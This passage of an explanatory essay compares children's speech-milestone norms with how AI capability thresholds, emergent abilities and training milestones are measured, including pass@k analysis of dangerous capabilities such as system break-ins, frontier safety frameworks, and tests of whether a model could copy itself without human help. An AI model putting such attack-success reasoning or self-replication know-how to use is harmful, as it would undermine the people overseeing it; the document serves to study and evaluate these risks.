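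*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps only under right-or-wrong scoring. A smoother measure, such as accuracy per digit, is better for forecasting because it can show progress while the score for whole answers is still near zero. But nine correct digits are useless to someone who needs a ten-digit account number, so a jump in fully correct answers makes the model suddenly more useful to that person, even if accuracy per digit rose gradually.

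### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Continuous measures don't remove every jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures started to improve at about the same point, when the model's *pre-training loss* (its average surprisal when it predicts text) fell below a certain level.

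*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found something similar in small models trained on number sequences. Larger models gained an ability after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes gained it at about the same loss. Loss may therefore be a better guide than model size to when some skills appear.

Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. Under it, an ability is emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't. This avoids the argument about model size but still requires a threshold for deciding whether a model has the ability.

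The jump on MMLU may also reflect the test's format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model that doesn't name one of the options scores zero, even if it could answer correctly in another format. Similarly, a child who doesn't understand the picture-naming game may say none of the test words.

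### When copies split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues instead attribute sudden jumps to differences between training seeds. They trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Every copy failed at the smallest sizes. At larger sizes, the copies split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, and the high-accuracy group grew as the models got larger.

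The most common score therefore jumped once the successful group became the larger one, while the average rose more smoothly. A developer who trained one copy at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that gave each pattern on a counting task.

To check whether exact-match scoring, which marks answers only right or wrong, had created the two groups, they also used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token in the answer. The copies still formed two groups, so the split was not just a product of the scoring.

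When Zhao and colleagues added layers to the model, successful copies first appeared abruptly rather than gradually, at three layers. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes, so a developer who trained only one copy of each size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the task.

Average accuracy can jump too. In another experiment, 80 copies learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The example questions fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. When 10% of the training sentences favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on sentences where the two rules gave different questions jumped from near zero to 80%. Most copies had switched rules, but some still scored zero.

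Model size also changed the pattern. When 90% of the sentences favoured the correct rule, copies with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while most copies with six layers reached 100% and some got 0%. The larger design could therefore have a smaller share of successful copies if success means more than 50% accuracy, but it clearly has a larger share if the threshold is 90%.

The evidence from larger language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took a trained model with half a billion parameters, replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the 80 copies again formed two groups. But the copies had started with most of their parameters in common, and the better group's scores began at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

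Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the idea by training ten copies of Pythia from scratch at each of five sizes. In one task, the model was given a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to predict the 9. A copy counted as having the skill if it gave the correct continuation the highest probability.

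All ten copies at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some smaller copies never did. Copies of the same size also learned it at different points in training. The probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. The change could have been smooth within that gap, but it was still very fast, because the gap was usually 0.7% of the run.

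Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause of the jump in the models' *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words or symbols a model uses at each point. When they copied some of these patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. This makes it hard to attribute the jump to scoring.

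These tests used one prompt at a time, and the date of the jump varied slightly between prompts. Averaging over many prompts would spread the jumps out, as would the fitted learning curves for words, which average over hundreds of passages. Averaging can therefore make sudden changes look gradual, while all-or-nothing scoring can have the opposite effect.

### What a majority threshold hides

Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model and counts a skill as acquired when at least six of them succeed in more than half of their attempts. The table compares two hypothetical ways average accuracy could rise from 40% to 60%.

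| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups: copies that always succeed (the rest always fail) | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All improve together: each copy's pass rate | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy in either case | 40% | 60% |
| Acquired, in either case? | No | Yes |

When the copies fall into two groups, the milestone doesn't show that four already had the skill at the earlier checkpoint and four still lack it at the later one. Only two copies changed in between. When all the copies improve together, the share that pass goes from none to all, even though each improves by only 20 percentage points and still fails two attempts in five.

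With a stricter group threshold, such as 75% of copies, the skill counts as acquired at the later checkpoint only where all the copies improved together. A stricter individual criterion favours the two-group case instead, as in the earlier example of four copies.

Olmsted's results for *s* look more like children improving together, since at every age most of them were right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a majority of such children pass, many of them may still make frequent mistakes, and many of the children who fail may already say the sound correctly some of the time. If a skill instead splits copies into two groups, the majority's date doesn't apply to the minority, some of which may never learn it.

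## How high should the threshold be for a given decision?

Researchers who only want to describe how children learn to talk can report the 50%, 75% and 90% ages together. A school deciding whether a six-year-old gets speech therapy needs one threshold, and so does a company deciding whether to trust a model with a job. The right threshold depends on what happens to the children or models on each side of it, and on how much harm a mistake would do.

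### From norms to school cut-offs

American public schools provide free speech therapy to children who qualify under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act. According to *Evaluating Children in U.S. Public Schools With Speech Sound Disorders* (Ireland, McLeod and colleagues, 2020), a child must have an impairment that affects their education and must need specially designed instruction to make progress. The act forbids schools to decide whether a child qualifies based on a single measure alone.

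States add their own rules, and some of these turned a norm into a cut-off. Under Wisconsin's 2006 regulations, a child could count as impaired if they consistently got a sound wrong at an age when 90% of typically developing children say it correctly, though a low test score would also qualify them. New Jersey's regulations required "one or more sound production error patterns" past the age at which 90% of the population has mastered the sound. They did not specify whose norms to use. With the ages from Smit and colleagues, a New Jersey child might wait until nine or later for an evaluation, according to Ireland and colleagues. With the same 90% threshold but the ages from the newer reviews, a child who can't say *r* could be evaluated by six.

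The 2018 review by McLeod and Crowe made this difference hard to ignore, because it put *r* at age five when many clinicians had been using age eight. Ireland and colleagues quote a blog that called the reaction "That one time a journal article on speech sounds broke the SLP internet" (an SLP is a speech-language pathologist). In SLP Toolkit's *We have been interpreting the articulation norms all wrong* (2019), a clinician who had often used the Iowa and Nebraska age norms to justify treatment decisions wondered what had happened to those norms.

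In WiscLab's table of American studies, the latest age for *r* is eight and the average is about five and a half. Clinicians who switched to the new chart replaced one study at the late end of that range with an average of many, so the change in the expected age did not reflect a change in children's speech.

Storkel (2019), in *Using Developmental Norms for Speech Sounds*, reviewed the norms of Sander, of Shriberg, and of Smit and colleagues, and concluded that using a strict age cut-off in isolation goes against the norms' intended use. Such a cut-off treats normal development as less varied than it is, and diagnosing a disorder takes more than one measure. Smit and colleagues had also warned against using the ages in their norms this way.

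Ireland and colleagues describe three six-year-olds to show what a single cut-off would miss. All three make errors that, by current norms, they should have outgrown.

| | Riley | Kendall | Jaiden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | *f* for *th*, *w* for *l* and *r* | Lisp on *s*, *z* and similar sounds | *w* for *r* |
| Effect at school | Rarely understood, teased, refuses to present in class | None reported | Makes the same errors in spelling |
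| Can say the sounds when prompted | Not *l* or *r* | Yes | Only some *r* sounds at the start of words |
| Qualifies for therapy | Yes | No | Yes |

A cut-off based on current norms would treat all three alike. One based on the older age for *r* would turn Jaiden away, even though Jaiden needs help. Kendall does not need help, despite a test score more than 1.5 standard deviations below average. Jaiden's error is also fairly common at that age. In *Red flags for speech impairment*, about a fifth of children aged 6;0 to 6;5 still counted as gliding.

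Schools can reply that they need a rule they can apply, and that a published age is at least easy to explain and hard to make exceptions to. Without a rule, whether a child qualifies may depend on which clinician does the evaluation or how hard the parents push. Ireland and colleagues note that states write guidance partly to make practice more consistent. They also warn that schools are short of speech-language pathologists, and that labelling a child disabled without enough evidence violates the child's civil rights.

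That reply justifies using a cut-off to decide which children to look at more closely, which Storkel's argument doesn't rule out. *Speech Sound Development* (Thomas, 2022), a memo from North Carolina's education department, takes roughly this position. It gives schools a chart of 90% ages but says that norms alone are never enough to establish a disability. For a mild distortion of a single sound, it suggests a limited period of group help without a disability label.

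Adding other measures, however, doesn't remove the need to choose thresholds. Guidance from Wisconsin DPI, the state's education department, also includes whether people can understand the child and whether the child can produce the sound when prompted, and it sets a cut-off of 30% for prompting.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose a school tests 1,000 children, 80 of whom have a speech disorder, on one sound and gives everyone who fails a full evaluation. The school can test at the age when 90% of children pass, or earlier, at the age when 75% pass. The figures in the table are assumed.

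| | Test at the 90% age | Test at the 75% age |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fail | 100 | 250 |
| Disordered children who fail | 60 | 76 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 40 | 174 |
| Sensitivity: share of disordered children caught | 75% | 95% |
| Specificity: share of other children cleared | 96% | 81% |
| Share of failures with a disorder | 60% | 30% |

Testing at the 75% age catches 16 more children with a disorder and sends 134 more children without one for an evaluation, or about eight for each extra case. It is the better choice if missing a disordered child does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless evaluation. If M is the harm of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm, an evaluation is worthwhile when

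chance of a disorder > F / (F + M)

Among the 150 extra children who fail at the 75% age, the chance is 16 in 150, or 11%. That may well justify an hour or two of assessment, but it is a poor reason to put all 150 straight into a year of therapy, which would make F much larger. A school can therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for evaluating children than for treating them.

The table leaves out the harm of waiting. If the slope is 0.1 per month, the 75% age comes 11 months before the 90% age. Most of the 60 disordered children who fail the later test would also have failed the earlier one, so waiting could delay their help by almost a year. Some of the 20 missed children might still get help later if a parent or teacher raises a concern.

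Schools can't fill in this table from the norms. McLeod and Crowe looked for sensitivity and specificity in all 64 studies and found neither. A school can use a norm to estimate how many children will fail at a given age, but not how many of those children have a disorder. The 90% figure in state rules therefore doesn't rest on evidence that it separates children with a disorder from those without one well.

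A rule that counts an error on any sound could also pick out far more than a tenth of children, even if each sound is tested at its 90% age. Among children at exactly the 90% age for five different sounds, 41% will get at least one wrong if their errors on those sounds are unrelated, but only 10% will if the same children miss all five. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between.

### The CDC's move to 75%

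In February 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its milestone checklists for children from two months to five years old, which parents and pediatricians use to notice possible delays. Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues describe in *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools* how eight experts chose the new threshold. A milestone now belongs on the list for a given age only if the experts would expect at least 75% of children to reach it by then.

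The experts' reasoning resembles the screening example. If a list uses median ages, half of children won't have reached each milestone by the listed age, so a pediatrician learns little from a missed milestone and everyone is encouraged to wait and see. Parents of children with disabilities had told the CDC that advice to wait delayed their child's diagnosis. The experts thought a threshold of 85% or 90% would leave too many at-risk children without further screening, so they chose 75% as a compromise.

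The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association argues that some of the changes will instead slow or discourage referrals for early help. The CDC kept 94 milestones from the old lists and moved 31 of them to a different age, including 21 to a later one. Disability Scoop's *Changes To CDC's Developmental Milestone Checklists Met With Skepticism* (2022) gives the example of starting to talk, which moved from 12 months to 15. Lipkin, a pediatrician who worked on the revision, told the same outlet that the changes should increase referrals.

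Both predictions can be right. If half of children miss a milestone and pediatricians refer a fifth of those, they refer 10% of all children. If only a quarter miss it but pediatricians refer four fifths, they refer 20%. Referrals rise as long as pediatricians become more than twice as likely to act on a miss, but each referral based on that milestone comes three months later. The dispute is mainly about how pediatricians and parents behave. Zubler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these checklists, or others, improve early identification.

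The old lists may not have used a 50% threshold. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a study of 41,465 questionnaires from parents in three states, which found that generally more than 90% of children showed the listed behaviours by the CDC's ages. But the study counted children who showed a behaviour "somewhat" as well as those who showed it "very much", so the share would have been lower under a stricter criterion for each child.

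The new lists don't match the 75% threshold exactly either, because they cover only the ages of routine check-ups. Zubler and colleagues give the example of a milestone that 50% of children reach by 11 months and 90% by 16 months, which they would put on the 15-month list. If the percentages follow a logistic curve, 75% of children reach it by 13 and a half months and about 85% by 15 months. The effective threshold for this milestone is therefore about 85%, which the experts considered too high.

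For some milestones there is even less data. In *More on the CDC Developmental Milestones*, Oster tried to find the source for a new milestone, that a child says about 50 words at 30 months. On researchers' vocabulary checklists, a child with only 50 words at that age is well below the 10th percentile. One small study cited in support of the milestone found that children reached 50 words at 18 months on average.

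The milestone could still match a 75% threshold if parents who count from memory remember only about a sixth of their child's words, but Oster found no evidence for that figure. The CDC's authors replied that normative data were hard to find and that they had also used clinical opinion. About a fifth of the 159 milestones on the new lists have no normative data.

The CDC says its checklists are meant to start conversations and should not affect who qualifies for services. A low threshold is easier to defend for that purpose because a false alarm may lead only to a conversation or a short questionnaire. *Standardization of a Developmental Milestone Scale Using Data From Children in Israel* uses a 95% threshold, so only about one child in 20 has not reached a given milestone by the listed age. A missed milestone is therefore a stronger reason for concern, but it is identified later.

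### When does a model succeed often enough to use?

Whether a model is good enough for a job also depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose an agent issues refunds without supervision. Each correct refund saves the company $10 and each wrong one costs it $990. If p is the agent's pass rate, using it pays only when

10p > 990(1 − p)

which requires a pass rate above 99%. Now suppose an employee can check each refund for $1, catches every mistake and stops it before any money moves. Using the agent then pays whenever 10p is more than 1, so a pass rate of just over 10% is enough. The model and the task are the same, but the required rate falls from 99% to 10% because someone checks the work.

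Few jobs have such clear prices, and an average cost can hide a rare disaster. But the calculation shows why we have to describe the job before we can put a number on "reliable enough".

### When is a rare success dangerous?

For a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer system, a low pass rate may be enough to cause harm. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

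1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This is pass@k with k = 100. A developer who counted the capability only at 50% success or higher would record it as absent. The table shows how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
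| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Showing that a success rate is very low takes as many runs as showing that it is very high. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 failures in a row. After six, they can be equally confident only that it is below 39%.

The 63% figure can be far too high, though, if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model can break into 2% of systems, where it succeeds half the time, and can never break into the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen system has only a 2% chance of getting in, because every attempt fails on the other 98% of systems. An attacker who will accept any system can try 100 different ones, and the chance of at least one success is again 63%.

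Failed attempts can also end the attack. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9%

even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying for ever. A company that detects misuse and closes the account has a similar effect, as long as the attacker can't easily open another one.

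Other attempts each take weeks of work or scarce materials, so few people will make 100 of them. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. It's easy to see whether a program has opened a locked file, but 100 sets of instructions with one good set among them are of little use to someone who can't tell which set is good.

Checking matters even more when a plan has several steps. Suppose a model gets each of three steps right 1% of the time. If the attacker can test only the finished result, a complete attempt works one time in a million, and 100 attempts have a 0.01% chance of success. If the attacker can test each step separately and make 100 attempts at each, the chance of getting all three right is about 25%. A pass rate for the whole task is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless the tester also knows whether people can check the individual steps.

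### What safety frameworks use as a threshold

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that tie safety measures to *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could make severe harm much more likely. These thresholds mostly describe a real-world effect and don't specify a success rate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningfully helping novices create known biological or chemical threats. It doesn't specify how often the help must work. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) sets its threshold at giving people with limited resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so a low success rate can count if the possible damage is great enough. But the framework doesn't specify that rate.

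Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, included numerical thresholds for one set of tests, on whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning level was passing half of the tasks. Anthropic defended the lenient criterion for each task by arguing that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty. Even so, a model with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

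Outsiders can repeat the test if a threshold is defined as a success rate. A threshold that describes an effect is closer to what people fear, but deciding whether a model has reached it takes judgement. That judgement may be unavoidable, since the same success rate can be harmless or dangerous depending on who can make the attempts and how many they get.

### A threshold met in advance

One of Anthropic's current thresholds does include a number, for the speed of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reaches it when AI's help with research makes capabilities improve twice as fast. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated one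 day earlier and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

METR had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic and, five days before the filing, had published its own estimate of the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

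A threshold of two falls in the middle of this uncertainty, so we can't tell from the measurements whether Anthropic had crossed it. The answer also depends on whether the doubling has to come from AI alone. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would bring it to only about 1.7 times the old pace, so the total could pass two well before AI's own contribution does.

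Anthropic's August risk report shows that a sharp cut-off can hide how close and how uncertain an estimate is. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems right because the uncertainty is much larger than the 0.03 gap.

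METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Similarly, a child can miss a milestone without having a disorder.

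The case for acting on expected progress is that measurements arrive late. A company needs months of results to establish that its pace has doubled, and by then it may be training a more capable model. As with the earlier screening age, acting sooner risks a false alarm in exchange for more time to respond. The company may lose fairly little from a false alarm if it responds by improving security and testing. It would lose much more by stopping training, so it might reasonably want stronger evidence before doing that.

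However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the company making the forecast also bears the burden of acting on it. In an earlier case, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's problems included its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

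Even METR's access to internal data only partly solves this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can compare the published estimate of 1.9 with the threshold of two, but they can't judge most of the evidence that might show whether Anthropic is above or below it.

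## What would milestone norms for AI models have to report, and would they be worth having?

The main objection to milestone norms for AI models is that a model can be tested directly. A company that wants to know whether a model can issue refunds can give it a thousand test refunds and count the mistakes. A table showing when 75% of similar models could do the job would add little. A clinician needs a speech norm because a lisp at four doesn't show by itself whether a child needs help, since other children of that age also get *s* wrong and later learn it. A finished model won't correct its errors as it ages. Nobody expects it to issue refunds by a certain age, so it can't be late in learning to.

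The objection draws on Glaser's 1963 distinction between two kinds of test. A *norm-referenced* test compares a person with other people, as an IQ test does. A *criterion-referenced* test compares a person with a fixed standard, as a driving test does, so everyone or no one might pass. Speech norms combine the two. The individual criterion is a fixed standard, and the group threshold turns the results into an age that can be used to compare one child with others.

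Norm-referenced tests need a stable population, and Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that AI doesn't have one. Developers train only a few models at each size and keep changing the designs. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, likewise call a population of models a "very volatile" reference point. An unchanged model may be average this year and near the bottom next year.

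Burden would rather measure something like the largest maze a system can reliably solve, a result that doesn't change when other systems improve. Burden acknowledges that a fixed standard requires a better understanding of the ability being measured. Size is an obvious measure of a maze's difficulty, but reasoning has no equally obvious one.

The objection has less force for a developer who is about to train a model and has nothing to test yet.

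### Predicting the next training run

A developer could use records of earlier runs to judge when a skill should appear, which skills should come first and whether a new run is going wrong. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested the timing by training 30 small models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. The skill was a form of copying: when a sequence starts to repeat, the model continues it as it went the first time. All 30 models acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. That range is already a useful norm, because it suggests that the next seed will acquire the skill within about 13% of step 6,500.

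Howe then narrowed the prediction by using an earlier sign, an attention pattern that links each symbol to the one before it. The pattern typically formed 975 steps before the skill appeared. Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction window about 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within it in all 15 remaining runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, also held for all ten new models with a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

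The rule failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the model, more than doubled the gap between the sign and the skill. A proportional rule, in which the skill appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign does, did better and held in all five new runs. The steps at which they appeared varied by a factor of three across Howe's experiments, so a norm stated in training steps applies only to one set of training settings.

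Howe also trained models that could not acquire the skill, to check for false alarms. The attention pattern formed in all ten of these models when the language made it useful for other reasons. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms. A developer who had studied only successful runs would not have found this problem. All the models were tiny, and few skills have such a well-understood early sign.

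The order in which skills appear may carry over between models better than their dates. When Liu and colleagues dated each task by when a model reached 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation between models was 0.86. It was 0.79 when they required 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, so the order depended little on the threshold. They also predicted how accuracy on a combined task, such as translating a word and capitalising it, would change during training. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. Because these predictions used the same model's results on other tasks, they could save some testing during a training run but couldn't forecast a run that hadn't started.

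The evidence is mixed on whether developers can spot unusual training runs early. Van der Wal and colleagues divided training into five stages, based on statistics such as the average size of a model's parameters. Eight of the ten copies with 410 million parameters went through the stages in order. The two whose training became unstable entered the third stage too early and failed to move on to the fourth, long before their scores fell. However, reliably predicting a copy's final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run. Two unstable runs are also too few to show how often such a warning would be wrong.

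Developers who train their largest model only once would have to take its norms from smaller models. Those norms would probably place milestones too late, since Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire skills earlier on average. Small models could still help to detect trouble, because stages derived from models with only 31 million parameters also singled out the two unstable runs. Norms therefore seem most worthwhile for developers who train similar models repeatedly, and least worthwhile for people who only use the finished models.

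### Milestones that compare models with people

Comparing each model with people also avoids relying on an unstable population of models. Many such milestones concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The table shows the "Levels of AGI" that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023).

| Level | Performance on a task |
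|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

These percentages work in the opposite direction from group thresholds. If 90% of five-year-olds can say a sound, saying it is ordinary for that age, whereas a model at the 90th percentile performs at a level that only one skilled adult in ten reaches. The percentile also describes a single model, so it doesn't show what share of models, or of copies of that model, would do as well.

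A model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a model only with adults who have the skill being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose one in five of those adults can program. A model that outperforms half of the programmers, and everyone who can't program, is at the 50th percentile by the first method and the 90th by the second.

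*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult" and scores it from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. A score of 90% describes how close one system comes to that standard, not the percentage of people or models that meet it.

Scoring above the median also means something different when abilities are combined. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and describe a system that beats the human median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. But few people are above the median in everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The abilities are related in practice, so the true figure is higher, but beating every median still takes much more than average ability.

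Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks. They don't specify the exact share, but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%. A tester would also have to decide how many runs of each task must succeed. "Competent AGI" therefore needs a percentile of people, a share of tasks and a pass rate, and only the percentile has a number so far.

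A high percentile on a test may also mean less for a model than for a person. People who do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems. Burden points out that computer programs have beaten most people at these puzzles since the 1990s, and that a program could solve them perfectly yet be useless at everything else.

### A worked example with ten seeds

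Suppose a developer trains ten seeds of one design and tests each at five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, every seed attempts 20 tasks ten times each, for 10,000 runs in total. A seed solves a task if it succeeds in at least eight of the ten runs, and it passes the test if it solves at least 18 tasks. The last column shows what would happen if five successful runs were enough to solve a task. All results are invented.

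| Training step | Seeds that pass (8 of 10 runs) | 95% interval for the share of seeds | Seeds that pass (5 of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | Under 1% to 45% | 3 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 12% to 74% | 6 |
| 40,000 | 6 | 26% to 88% | 8 |
| 80,000 | 8 | 44% to 97% | 9 |
| 160,000 | 9 | 55% to almost 100% | 10 |

Under the stricter rule, the share of seeds that count as having the skill reaches 50% at step 40,000, 75% at step 80,000 and 90% at step 160,000. Under the looser rule, it reaches those levels at steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Loosening the rule for each seed halves the number of steps to every milestone, although the seeds and their answers are the same.

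The halving is only approximate, because each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before. The share passed 50% between steps 20,000 and 40,000 under the stricter rule, and between steps 10,000 and 20,000 under the looser one. Interpolating with a logistic curve on a log scale puts the crossings at about steps 28,000 and 16,000, a ratio of 1.8.

The criterion is also stricter than it looks. A seed that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task would pass the test only about 2% of the time, because falling short on three tasks by chance is enough to fail it. If all tasks are equally hard and the runs are independent, a seed must succeed in about 87% of its runs to have an even chance of passing, compared with about 62% under the looser rule.

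Ten seeds are too few to locate the milestones precisely. The interval is entirely below 50% at step 10,000 and entirely above it at step 160,000, but it includes 50% at every checkpoint in between, so the true 50% date could be almost anywhere in that range. The results show only that the 90% date comes after step 40,000. By the same arithmetic as for repeated runs, the developer would need 29 seeds, all passing, to be 95% confident that more than 90% of seeds have the skill.

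### What a report should include

Someone who reads only that "90% of models acquire the skill by step 160,000" can't tell any of this. The table lists what a report on the example would have to include.

| What to report | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The group | Ten seeds with the same design, data and settings, none left out | "90%" could otherwise mean a share of runs or tasks |
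| The individual criterion | 18 of 20 tasks, each in at least 8 of 10 runs | A looser rule halves the dates |
| The tasks and prompts | The same 20 tasks with the same wording | Every seed might fail the same two tasks |
| The whole curve | 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 seeds | Readers can apply their own threshold |
| Several thresholds, with intervals | 50%, 75% and 90% | Ten seeds leave wide uncertainty |
| The first and last checkpoints | One seed passes at the first, and one still fails at the last | These seeds have only a limit on their dates |
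| Whether the skill lasts | Unknown from the counts alone | Seeds can lose a skill |

The counts don't show whether skills last, because they don't include which seeds passed. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, the number of seeds that pass rises from six to eight. Two more seeds may have learned the skill, or four may have learned it while two others lost it. The developer has to follow each seed separately to find out.

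Studies of similar skills have reached different results on whether a skill lasts once acquired. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a copy could continue a repeated sequence, it didn't go back to a wrong answer. Howe measured the attention pattern behind a similar skill in the original 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and the pattern's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. The results may differ because a model can still answer an easy prompt correctly after the underlying pattern has weakened.

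A developer with only one copy can still report everything in the table except a share of seeds. This would be a record of one model's development, like a parent's diary of a child's first words, and the developer shouldn't present it as a norm.

### Leaked and exhausted tests

Dates can also be wrong because test questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose ten of the 20 tasks in the example have leaked and every seed has memorised the answers. A seed then needs to solve only eight of the other ten, so the standard on unseen tasks falls from 90% to 80%. Training more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would all learn from the same text, and their agreement would make the date look more trustworthy. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping questions private and having an independent organisation check the tasks and results.

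Even a private test can become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best models, which researchers call *saturation*. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy, and by that rule nearly all the pre-2025 reasoning benchmarks it covers are saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) instead looks at whether the top models' scores are too close to separate, which can happen well before any model has mastered the task. After accounting for a benchmark's age, it found that keeping questions private did not systematically reduce saturation.

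*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation under that second approach. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions are the first to stop being useful. A question that a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly gives only about 4% as much information about its ability as one with a 50% chance. The same arithmetic makes a 99% age so hard to measure.

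Developers often respond by dropping old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. That may be a sensible use of testing time, but it prevents direct comparison with older models.

A test that is too easy for finished models can still show when a model acquires a skill during training. Each new model starts from random numbers, so the questions are hard for it at first. Similarly, a picture of a sun can still test *s* almost a century after the first norms, because each new child has to learn the sound. Developers may need to save checkpoints earlier in training if newer models learn faster, but they don't need to replace the test unless its questions have leaked.

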